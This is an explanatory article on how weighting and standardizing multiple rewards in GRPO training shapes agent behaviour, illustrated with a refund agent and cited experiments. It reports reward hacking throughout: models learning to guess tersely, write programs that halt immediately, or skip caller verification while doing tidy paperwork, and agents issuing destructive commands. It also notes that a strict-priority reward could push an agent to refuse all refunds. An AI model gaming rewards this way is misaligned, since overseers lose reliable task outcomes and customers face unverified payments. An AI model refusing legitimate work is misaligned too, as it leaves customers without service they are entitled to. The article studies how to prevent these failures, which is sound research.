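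If the developer adds the two rewards, the side-seeking behavior earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more on average, because it always succeeds and the main task succeeds only most of the time. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the side-seeking behavior earns 1.10 per attempt and pursuing the main task earns 1.01.

The theorem covers symmetric rules, which give the same result when the two rewards are swapped, provided they reward one success more than none and two at least as much as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update pushes the probability of the side-seeking behavior towards 1, whatever mixture the model starts with. In one calculation, the model started out pursuing the main reward 45% of the time and the side reward 5%. It first did more of the main task, then switched, and after about 10,000 updates it pursued the side reward 99% of the time.

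The model's choice would have been right if the developer really valued brevity as much as correctness, but if only correctness mattered, it would have been wrong whenever ρ is above zero.

The theorem doesn't directly cover severity weights, since a score that weights verification at 5 and a reason code at 1 is not symmetric. For unequal weights, Li and colleagues give a threshold for training that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in the group. Training favors the main behavior if the side weight divided by the main weight is less than ρ, the success rate of attempts at that behavior. Suppose verification has a weight of 10 and the nine formalities together form a side reward with a weight of 9. The ratio is 0.9, so this model predicts that the agent will drop verification if its attempts succeed less than 90% of the time, even though a weight of 10 is enough to rank every finished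 trajectory correctly.

That prediction is too pessimistic for most refund calls, because the agent can usually both verify the caller and complete the paperwork. It fits better when the agent has only a few tool calls left, or when the caller has lost the security code and insisting on it is useless. If verification attempts never fail, ρ equals 1, and under equal weights the theorem no longer predicts an advantage for the formalities. Instead, whichever of the two behaviors is more common at the start wins.

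### Short guesses instead of solutions

Li and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by training several on hard mathematics problems. The main reward was for a correct final answer, and the side reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. A short correct solution was possible, so a model could earn both rewards.

They compared several ways of combining the rewards. The additive rule averages them. The minimum rule gives a reward only if the answer is both correct and short. The Lagrangian rule adjusts the weight on brevity during training. The gated rule rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after 500 steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts is correct.

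| Reward | Pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Attempts both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Additive | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Four of the rules produced a model that writes nine tokens, just enough for a standard phrase and a guessed number. It still beats the untrained model, probably because the untrained model's long solutions often hit the 512-token limit. But it solves about a third as many problems as a model trained on correctness alone.

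The additive rule rewards this behavior. A guess is right about 21% of the time and always short, so it earns 0.60 on average. The model trained on correctness alone would earn only 0.35 under the same rule.

The 0.9/0.1 rule is more troubling because it ranks the two models correctly. Under it, the guessing model earns 0.28 and the correctness-only model would earn 0.47, yet training on this rule still produced a model that guesses. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which can magnify even a small side reward when no attempt is correct. A developer can therefore choose weights that score the better behavior higher and still get the worse one.

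The minimum rule fails for another reason. It gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it also gives none for a correct solution that runs too long. At the start of training, almost every correct solution was too long, and guessing quickly was an easy way to get an occasional answer that was both correct and short. Requiring every criterion to be met at once helped in the medical study but did badly here. An operating policy that withholds all credit until every formality is complete could likewise discourage careful work, because an agent that verifies the caller but forgets a reason code would get no credit.

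The Lagrangian result has little bearing on cost thresholds for violations, despite the name, because the rule required at least half of all answers to be short and did not limit anything harmful. Once enough answers were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model never recovered. It had presumably stopped writing full solutions, so its groups contained nothing better for training to reinforce. If the same happens to agents, a developer who notices skipped verifications halfway through training may have to return to an earlier version of the model, because correcting the reward won't be enough.

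### The gate

The successful rule is called Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. For two rewards it is

reward = main × (1 + λ × side) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, as in these experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In refund terms, the paperwork would count only after a proper verification, and a verified call with poor paperwork would still earn something.

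In the same three-behavior model, Li and colleagues prove that the gate leads GRPO's average update to the main-seeking behavior for any positive λ, provided ρ is above zero and η is below 1. With the gate, single-attempt accuracy on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the additive rule. Gating was therefore slightly less accurate than rewarding correctness alone, but it doesn't require the developer to find a precise weight.

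TAG can also choose the main reward by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least, on the theory that a reward with an easy loophole will lead the model to behave strangely. In these experiments, it always chose correctness. A company with an operating policy hardly needs this step, since it presumably knows which of its rules are serious.

The gate also worked when the models wrote programs. One side reward went to any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, a limit that no correct program met. Under the additive rule, Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that stop immediately, and its pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.108. With the gate, it reached 0.585, almost the same as the 0.593 it reached when trained on correctness alone.

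Some runs without a gate collapsed less badly. On two Llama models with the brevity reward, the Lagrangian rule kept accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 when training rewarded only correctness. With the gate, accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, so those runs also lost noticeable accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

### Lower weights mostly bought time

The obvious alternative to a gate is a smaller side reward. Li and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad side reward, which the model received whenever its final answer was a negative number. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

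Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B used weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% or 3%, compared with 31% when the model was trained on correctness alone. Testing the model halfway through training could have made the smallest weight look safe.

The 0.9/0.1 weighting worked in one case out of four. In that case, on Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 from rewarding correctness alone, and only 4% of answers were negative. The weighting failed on the same model with the brevity reward, and on the smaller model with either side reward. Qwen3-4B may have been good enough at mathematics to find correct answers before it learned the trick.

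Even that success may not have lasted with more training. When the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with equal weights and the negative-answer reward, its accuracy stayed within 2% of the correctness-only model's for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%. A single run in which accuracy holds up for 500 steps is therefore weak evidence that a weight is safe.

These experiments pair one hard task with one easy reward, and most of the trouble arises because the model often fails at the hard task. Verification is usually easy. An agent that can check a security code with a single tool call should succeed much more often than a small model does on difficult mathematics. The results apply best to serious rules that the agent often can't follow without giving up the task, such as getting a supervisor's approval when no supervisor is available.

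### Evidence from tool-using agents

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to testing this on agents. Li and Shi trained models on simulated system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. When the reward counted only task success, the agents learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When they added a penalty for each violation, almost every episode was free of violations and task success stayed high.

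They also used TerminalBench, in which agents type real commands into a computer. The penalty there covered destructive commands, such as deleting files wholesale. Qwen3-4B averaged 3.71 violations per episode when trained on success alone and 0.66 when trained with the penalty. With the penalty, it also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either reward, so destructive shortcuts can rarely have led to success.

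This is good evidence that agents break rules that the reward doesn't cover, and that penalties can teach them to stop. It doesn't show what happens when minor credits can offset a serious violation. Li and Shi attach each penalty to the action that broke the rule and each procedural credit to the action that earned it, so credit for a well-kept log doesn't directly offset the penalty for a destructive command in the same trajectory. A single compliance score for the whole trajectory doesn't keep the two separate. Their method also needed some scripted examples of good conduct, and every agent trained with a penalty but no reward for success learned to do nothing.

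*Policy-Verified Self-Training* studies a similar setting, in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks under written rules and encounter hidden instructions meant to mislead them. Training cut the share of trajectories with a violation from 37.2% to 10.3%. The paper defines a reward that subtracts a penalty for each forbidden call from task success, but doesn't train on it. The model learned instead from pairs of trajectories, one successful and free of violations and the other with at least one violation. Under this training, nothing an agent does can make up for a violation, so the study doesn't test whether agents make the trade.

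The best counterevidence comes from Loye and colleagues, whose agents became much safer when trained with GRPO on a weighted sum. Their reward does allow high scores on some dimensions to offset the penalty for breaking a non-negotiable criterion, because that penalty affects only one of the four dimensions. When they removed the dimension for correct tool inputs, the safety score rose by 6.2 points and general tool use fell by 3.8, so the parts of the sum evidently conflicted to some extent.

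But 2,000 of their 2,353 training tasks were harmful requests. Refusing them is both safe and an easy way to score well, so the agent seldom had to choose between following a serious rule and earning easy points. The refund agent faces that choice on an ordinary, legitimate call. Loye and colleagues also report overall failure rates, which can fall even if the agent breaks one rule more often.

Some agent rewards make the trade explicit. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for agents that work through long visual tasks, divides each task into subgoals and subtracts the value of one average subgoal for each protocol violation. On a task with ten equal subgoals, a violation lowers the reward by 0.1. If the violation lets the agent complete two subgoals it would otherwise miss, the reward still rises by a net 0.1. This penalty may be reasonable for a clumsy click, but it would be too small for an unauthorized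 payment.

Developers who check for reward hacking may also miss this trade because they are looking for other signs. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains models, including agents, using the share of required criteria they meet as the reward. The researchers watched for answers that meet criteria in wording but not in substance, and for answers that exploit a checker's known biases, such as favoring longer answers. A refund agent that skips verification but does all its paperwork properly would show neither sign.

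A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could train copies of one agent on the refund rules with verification weighted at 5, 10 and 50, and another copy with a gate. The training calls would include enough callers who can't produce a security code to give the agent an incentive to skip verification. At regular points in training, the developer would measure the share of calls that end in an unverified payment, separately from the compliance score. The runs would need to continue well after the score levels off, because the 30B model collapsed so late.

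## Why can a severity weight lose its meaning during training?

GRPO standardizes the scores in each group of attempts by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division removes the scale on which the developer wrote the weights, so verification weights of 5, 10 and 50 produce exactly the same update in many groups.

### Two groups of eight refunds

Suppose eight attempts at the same refund all skip verification. Four follow all nine procedural rules and score 9 points, and the other four omit the reason code and score 8. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training pushes the agent at full strength to include the reason code. It doesn't push the agent to verify, because every attempt skipped verification and the positive and negative advantages cancel out.

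In a second group, seven attempts skip verification, one verifies, and all eight keep every procedural rule. With a weight of 5 on verification, the scores are 9 and 14, and the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. With a weight of 50, the scores are 9 and 59, but the advantages are the same. The advantages correctly favor verification, but the weight doesn't affect their size.

The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8.0 in the first group, where the attempts differed over a reason code, and 5.3 in the second, where they differed over paying a stranger. The first group therefore gets a larger total push.

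### Why the gap cancels

The same thing happens in any group with only two different scores. Suppose K of the n attempts get the higher score, and the gap between the two scores is g. Then

mean = lower score + g × K/n

standard deviation = g × √(K(n − K)) / n

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

advantage of the higher-scoring attempts = √((n − K)/K)

advantage of the lower-scoring attempts = −√(K/(n − K))

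The gap g appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A severity weight can therefore affect the result only by changing which attempts score higher. For example, a group might contain four S trajectories, which skip verification but keep all the formalities, and four P trajectories, which verify but keep only three of the formalities. S gets +1 when the verification weight is 5 and −1 when it is 7. Raising the weight further, from 7 to 50, has no effect.

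Li and colleagues derive this formula, which helps explain why smaller side weights mostly delayed the collapse in their experiments. If no attempt in a group earns the main reward, the side reward gets the full advantage no matter how small its weight is.

In a group with three or more different scores, the weights still have some influence because the ratios between the score gaps stay the same. But the size of a gap in one group still can't be compared with the size of a gap in another.

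### The effective weight of a rule

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) worked out the general case while adding limits on rule violations to GRPO. Its method uses a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the agent breaks a rule too often and falls once the agent complies. This only works if a higher multiplier puts more pressure on the agent to follow the rule.

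If the training program adds up the terms first and standardizes the total, each rule gets an effective weight of

λₖ × σₖ / σ

where λₖ is the rule's multiplier or fixed severity weight, σₖ is how much compliance with that rule varies within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the total score. The effective weight multiplies the rule's own standardized score. For a rule that a share p of the attempts keep, σₖ is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half of them keep it and zero when all or none do, as with verification in the first refund group.

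Every severity weight also affects σ, so changing one changes the effective weights of all the others. Suppose half the attempts in a group verify the caller, half keep a privacy rule, and the two behaviors are uncorrelated. With weights of 5 for verification and 1 for privacy, the effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20. If the developer raises the verification weight to 50, the effective weights become 1.00 and 0.02. The tenfold increase strengthens the training signal for verification by 2% and weakens the signal for privacy by about 90%.

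The shared divisor shrinks all the other terms by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The order changes when the agent's behavior changes, because once all the attempts keep a rule, or all of them break it, their scores on that rule no longer differ and its term drops out.

### A lava weight of 0.01

Girgis and colleagues first tested this in a simulation, with a simple neural network as the agent. The agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal worth 1 point. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and each step onto lava subtracts 1 point times a fixed weight. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 1.

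When the terms were combined before standardizing, a lava weight of 0.01 already brought lava visits close to their minimum, so larger weights had little left to change. The two-level formula suggests why. In a group where every attempt reaches the goal, or none does, lava may be the only difference between attempts, and a weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as a weight of 1.

The same arithmetic that seems to favor safety here, where lava is the serious hazard, would also apply to a reason code with a weight of 0.01. Agents trained by combining the terms first also reached the goal less often than agents trained with each term standardized first. With adjustable multipliers and a 1% limit on lava visits, combining first drove visits almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small.

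The opposite error occurred in a driving simulator. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, scoring it on progress, comfort and three safety rules. The model most often broke the rule about staying on the drivable area, so one set of fixed weights gave that rule 0.8 out of a total of 1. The table shows how often the trained models stayed on the drivable area in real scenes, compared with 78.9% before this training.

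| Weights | Combined, then standardized | Standardized, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.25 each | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| 0.8 on the drivable area | 64.3% | 76.5% |
| Multipliers adjusted during training | 88.7% | 92.8% |

When the terms were combined first, more than tripling the weight on the drivable area raised compliance by less than 2 percentage points. With adjusted multipliers, the drivable-area multiplier came close to its maximum and the weight on progress and comfort fell almost to zero. Compliance still stayed below its 99% target throughout training, while progress kept rising. This is probably because in many scenes the planned paths either all stayed on the road or all left it, so GRPO could reinforce only differences in progress and comfort.

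Part of the problem is specific to comparing attempts within a group. The researchers also trained the model with a Lagrangian version of PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. This method kept the car on the drivable area 89.1% of the time and led to fewer at-fault collisions than either version of GRPO, but progress was slower and the second network, also large, had to be trained.

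### Standardizing each rule first

The researchers fix this by standardizing each term within the group, multiplying it by its weight, and only then adding the terms. In the first refund group, the advantages are still +1 and −1, because the reason code has a weight of 1. In the second, a verification weight of 5 now gives advantages of −1.9 and +13.2, and a weight of 50 gives advantages ten times as large. The group whose verification scores differed now has the larger influence, as the developer intended.

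However, standardizing distorts the comparison within a group. When only one attempt breaks a rule, the scores for that rule have a small spread, and dividing by it magnifies the violation. In a group of eight, a lone violation gets a standardized score of −2.65, compared with −1 for each violation if half the attempts break the rule. In a group of 16, a lone violation gets −3.87.

Standardizing each rule separately can undo a weight that satisfies the dominance condition. Suppose verification has a weight of 10 and nine procedural rules have a weight of 1 each. Four attempts skip verification but follow every procedural rule, three are flawless, and one verifies the caller but breaks all nine procedural rules. On the raw score, the last attempt gets 10 points and the unverified attempts get 9. After separate standardizing, the last attempt gets 10 − 9 × 2.65 = −13.8, while the unverified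 attempts get −10 + 9 × 0.38 = −6.6. Training now discourages breaking the nine procedural rules about twice as strongly as skipping verification. The verification weight would have to exceed 13.6 to restore the right order, and that threshold changes from group to group.

The distortion helps when the rare violation is the serious one, because training then very strongly discourages a single unverified payment among eight careful refunds. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

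Standardizing each reward separately also doesn't determine which reward matters most. Li and colleagues tried it with equal weights on correctness and brevity, and Qwen3-4B still ended up guessing. Its pass@4 was 0.217, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum.

### Leaving out the division

Another option is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as Stoianov and colleagues do for their customer service agent. The advantages in the first refund group are then ±0.5 points. In the second group, they are −0.6 and +4.4 points with a verification weight of 5, and −6.3 and +43.8 points with a weight of 50. The written weights keep their meaning within and between groups.

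A reward term with a small range can have too little influence on training for the model to learn it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of its outputs had the right format. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the average over five runs was 0%, though tool calls were nearly as accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in range probably contributed, since the reward for correct calls had six times the range of the reward for formatting.

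A refund agent trained with a verification weight of 50 might likewise never learn to log reason codes. Most companies would prefer missing codes to unverified payments, but they would still want the codes. Leaving out the division doesn't fix badly chosen weights either. Li and colleagues left it out, weighted correctness and brevity equally, and got a pass@4 of 0.212.

### Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one

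Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA also standardize each reward separately, but for a different reason. If one of two attempts earns nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group, adds the weighted results and then standardizes again across the whole training batch, which keeps the proportions between groups. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

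They found that weights still gave poor control when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. They trained a 7B model on math, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25.

Their remedy is to make the easy reward depend on the hard one:

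length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

More generally, a reward counts only when a more important reward reaches a set threshold. This resembles the gate that Li and colleagues tested, although Liu and colleagues still add the two rewards. The table shows the results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
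| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the untrained model on accuracy. Conditioning helped less on the other four benchmarks, where it changed GDPO's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. With ordinary GRPO, it lowered accuracy by about 1 point on three of the four and left the other unchanged.

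Conditioning also made the weight effective again. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily. A developer may therefore get better control by first making credit for paperwork depend on verification, then using weights to set how much the paperwork matters.

In the first refund group, conditioning gives all eight attempts a score of zero. Training no longer rewards the four tidy breaches, but the agent also learns nothing from the group.

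### Advantage priority inversion

In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) try to keep the information that conditioning discards. They start from two separately standardized advantages, A₁ for the primary aim and A₂ for an auxiliary one. The usual method adds them as A₁ + αA₂, where α is the auxiliary weight.

If A₁ and A₂ have opposite signs and α|A₂| is larger than |A₁|, the sum takes the sign of the auxiliary advantage. Training then reinforces an attempt that did badly on the primary aim, or discourages one that did well. Yuan and colleagues call this advantage priority inversion. A smaller α makes it rarer, but no fixed α rules it out, because the size of A₁ depends on how the other attempts in the group did. When seven of eight attempts skip verification, each of the seven has an A₁ of only −0.38, which a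 paperwork score modestly above the group's average can outweigh.

Their rule, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization or PAPO, treats agreement and conflict differently. (It has no connection with the *PAPO* paper on pass/fail rewards, which uses the same acronym.) Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

if A₁ and A₂ agree in sign, or either is zero: A = A₁ + αA₂

if they conflict: A = A₁ × (1 − tanh(α|A₂| / |A₁|))

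Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary advantage can therefore shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't reverse its sign. The GRPO version then standardizes the results within the group again.

Take the group with one verified attempt and seven unverified ones, and suppose that four of the unverified attempts have good paperwork and the other four attempts have poor paperwork. With α = 1, the rule gives these results:

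| Attempts | A₁ | A₂ | Plain sum, restandardized | PAPO before restandardizing | PAPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 verified, poor paperwork | +2.65 | −1 | +1.48 | +1.69 | +2.02 |
| 4 unverified, good paperwork | −0.38 | +1 | +0.56 | −0.004 | +0.31 |
| 3 unverified, poor paperwork | −0.38 | −1 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.08 |

PAPO strengthens the push towards the verified attempt and nearly halves the push towards the four tidy breaches. But the tidy breaches still get a positive advantage, because the last step subtracts a negative group mean. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change at this step, but they prove that an attempt with a positive A₁ always ranks above an attempt in the same group with a negative A₁.

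For a single yes-or-no rule such as verification, this usefully guarantees that every verified attempt ranks above every unverified one in its group, however many formalities the developer adds later. The first of its two gaps appears when all eight attempts skip verification. A₁ is then zero for all of them, so only the formalities affect the advantages, and restandardizing brings back the +1 and −1 from the first refund group, whatever the value of α.

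The second gap appears when A₁ combines several serious rules. Suppose one attempt has a single serious breach and poor paperwork (A₁ = −0.5, A₂ = −1), and another has two serious breaches and good paperwork (A₁ = −1.5, A₂ = +1). PAPO gives the first −1.5 and the second −0.63, so the worse attempt ranks higher. The proof doesn't cover this case because both attempts are below average on the primary aim.

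### PAPO on tool use and safety

Yuan and colleagues tested the rule on When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments in which some tasks need a tool and others don't. The primary reward was for a correct answer and the auxiliary one for making few tool calls. The two conflict on hard tasks, where the agent can save a call by guessing. A refund agent faces a similar choice when a security question costs it a call. These are the results for the versions trained with groups of attempts:

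| Model and training | Correct, all tasks | Correct, hard tasks | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 84.2% | 75.7% | 1.40 |
| Plain sum | 87.7% | 82.2% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 86.9% | 76.9% | 0.25 |
| PAPO | 89.9% | 84.9% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 58.9% | 55.9% | 1.42 |
| Plain sum | 76.0% | 66.2% | 0.38 |
| GDPO | 76.9% | 66.0% | 0.29 |
| PAPO | 81.1% | 74.6% | 0.44 |

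The smaller model gained most on hard tasks, where it made 0.87 calls per task with PAPO and 0.65 with the plain sum. It apparently learned to make calls that the plain sum discouraged. Models trained with the plain sum still did better than untrained ones, so these results don't resemble the collapse into guessing that Li and colleagues saw.

Two comparisons are missing. No model was trained on correctness alone, so the results don't show how much the auxiliary reward reduced accuracy. GDPO ran with equal weights and, judging by the description of the settings, without the conditioning that worked best for Liu and colleagues.

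On competition mathematics, with an auxiliary reward for short answers, the plain sum lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 53.4% to 51.0%. PAPO raised it to 59.9%, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit.

The safety experiment used models that answer questions about images, some of them harmful. Safety was the primary aim and helpfulness the auxiliary one. Yuan and colleagues used PPO and applied their rule to each token. On Qwen2-VL-7B, PAPO had the best safety results on both benchmarks, and its helpfulness was the best or close to it. It also improved safety on LLaVA-1.6-7B while keeping helpfulness high. One of the methods it beat on safety uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the balance between the two aims.

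This is encouraging for operating policies, because safety conflicts with helpfulness much as verification conflicts with a quick refund. But the models wrote answers rather than taking actions, and learned scoring models supplied both rewards. The experiment shows a better average balance between safety and helpfulness, which is weaker than showing that a particular serious violation became rare.

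### When the judge is surer about some rules

Weights can also change their meaning before any standardizing if a language model checks compliance and gives a continuous score. One common score is the log-probability of answering "yes, the rule was kept" minus the log-probability of "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score when a response meets the criterion minus its average score when it doesn't. A criterion with weight w and gain Δ then has an effective weight of w × Δ.

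The gains vary a lot. With Mistral-7B as the judge on a dataset with a correct verdict for every criterion, the average gain was 22 points and the standard deviation was about 9. Suppose a judge scores good verification 10 points higher than bad, and a logged reason code 30 points higher than a missing one. If verification has a weight of 10 and the reason code a weight of 1, their effective weights are 100 and 30. Nine formalities with the same weight and gain as the reason code would together count for 270, so the verification weight is far too small, even though it exceeds their combined weight of 9.

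Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it as a correction, even though they used the correct verdicts, which a developer normally wouldn't have. The share of groups that the judge's scores put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores, much as standardizing each criterion separately magnifies a rare violation.

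Clipping worked better. For each group of responses, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the share rose from 84.9% to 85.4% on the same dataset and from 37.0% to 42.1% on a harder one.

Clipping also helped in training. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with three runs for each scoring method. The model's score on a writing benchmark was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

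These tests weight every criterion equally and rate a response higher if it meets more of them, so they don't show whether a serious rule still outweighs minor ones after clipping. In the refund example, a clipping range 20 points wide would limit each formality like the reason code to 20, or 180 for all nine, while verification, with its gap of 10, would still count for only 100. Verification would need a weight above 18 to outweigh them, and the developer would have to measure the judge's gaps to know that. A program that reads the tool calls can avoid the problem for verification by returning 1 or 0, which gives every rule it checks correctly the same gain.

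## Can strict priority for serious rules be built into the reward?

A severity weight determines how much compliance with minor rules can make up for breaking a serious one, and the training method can change that amount. A lexicographic order rules out this trade-off. It compares two trajectories on the most important aim and considers the next aim only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when they share the first.

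The British driving test works similarly. A candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure, however well they drive otherwise.

The limit of 15 also illustrates the thresholded form of lexicographic order, in which all options that meet the threshold on the top aim count as tied and are then ranked by the next aim. A candidate with 3 minor faults and one with 14 get the same result, a pass.

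### Where score bands are enough

An ordinary number can represent the order if there are finitely many levels, because the developer can give each level its own band of scores. A verification weight that meets the dominance condition creates such bands. With 10 points for verification and 1 for each of the nine formalities, verified trajectories score between 10 and 19 and unverified ones between 0 and 9. Bands also work for repeated violations. If the agent can make up to three unverified payments, subtracting 10 points for each gives four separate bands.

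The bands must be further apart if the score covers many calls at once. Suppose the company scores the agent on 1,000 calls and wants avoiding one unverified payment to count for more than all the paperwork in the batch. The paperwork is worth up to 9,000 points, so the verification weight must exceed 9,000. For a million calls, it must exceed 9 million. The difference between two agents' underlying verification rates can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is large enough for every case.

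No formula can score every combination of a verification rate and good or bad paperwork in lexicographic order, where a higher rate always wins and paperwork matters only when rates are equal. At each rate, good paperwork would have to score higher than bad, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different rates couldn't overlap, because the higher rate must always win. Each gap would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so every rate would need a different fraction, but there are more rates between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

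### The axiom that strict priority breaks

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the problem to one of the assumptions behind ordinary rewards. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
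- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Strict priority violates continuity. Let A be a verified refund with perfect paperwork, B a verified refund with poor paperwork, and C a payment to an impostor. Continuity requires some chance of C at which a gamble between A and C is as good as B. Under strict priority there is no such chance, because the gamble is better than B if the chance of C is zero and worse than B if it is any higher.

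Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms always have a lexicographic representation, with a list of numbers in place of one. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which makes any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome worse than any entirely safe gamble. They prove that, if continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough:

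safe outcome: (0, u)

unsafe outcome: (−1, 0)

Here u is the ordinary value of a safe outcome. Averaged over a gamble, the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is the sum of each safe outcome's value multiplied by that outcome's probability.

They then extend this to sequences of events, on the assumption that past events don't affect preferences about future ones. The second number follows the rule

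value now = (chance that the rest stays safe) × reward now + γ × value of the rest

where γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward earned early therefore counts only if the trajectory stays safe to the end. A trajectory that contains the unsafe event gets (−1, 0) whatever else the agent did. The second number is what a veto computes, since a veto removes all reward from a trajectory with a serious violation. But a veto has no counterpart to the first number, so it doesn't put safety first when the agent's behavior varies from call to call.

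Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic aims suit only cases where no trade is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon. They also note that a single number may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. For example, a finite list of strategies has a smallest nonzero difference in safety. A developer who knew that difference could give safety a large enough weight, but a company that serves live customers doesn't know it.

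### When the top aim is a rate

If the top aim is to maximize a probability, even the smallest increase in it outranks every lower aim. An agent that avoids unverified payments on 99.001% of calls ranks above one that does so on 99.000%, even if the first does no paperwork and keeps every customer waiting for an hour.

In the earlier example with security questions, a weighted sum led the agent to stop at two. Under strict priority, a lexicographic order with "no payments to impostors" first, the agent would keep asking questions as long as each one made paying an impostor any less likely. Unless verification is perfect, this order would also rank refusing every refund above any agent that pays legitimate refunds, because an agent that never pays can't pay an impostor.

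The company can avoid this by stating what error rate it accepts, which gives the thresholded form. It can also make the top aim a step that the agent controls, such as asking the required questions before paying. An agent that always asks then ties on the top aim with one that refuses every refund, and it scores higher on the next aim, completing the refund. But a language model's output is somewhat random, so its rate of asking is never quite 100% and exact ties are rare.

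### Slack in the top aim

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training methods for such orders. (Skalse also led the work on hackable rewards.) They keep a separate reward for each aim. In one family of methods, the agent estimates how much of each reward every available action will eventually bring, and then chooses in three steps:

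1. Keep the actions whose estimate on the top aim is within a small amount τ of the best.
2. Among those, keep the actions within τ of the best on the next aim, and continue down the list.
3. Pick at random from the actions that remain.

The amount τ is the slack. Without it, noise in the estimates would determine nearly every choice. If two ways of verifying a caller are equally safe, the agent might estimate their values at 0.9412 and 0.9409. With no slack, it would choose the first every time, even if the second left much more time for paperwork.

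Too much slack makes the agent treat a real difference in safety as a tie. The proof that these methods reach the correct order requires τ to be smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions on any aim. Skalse and colleagues call this condition "quite strong", because a developer generally can't know that difference in advance.

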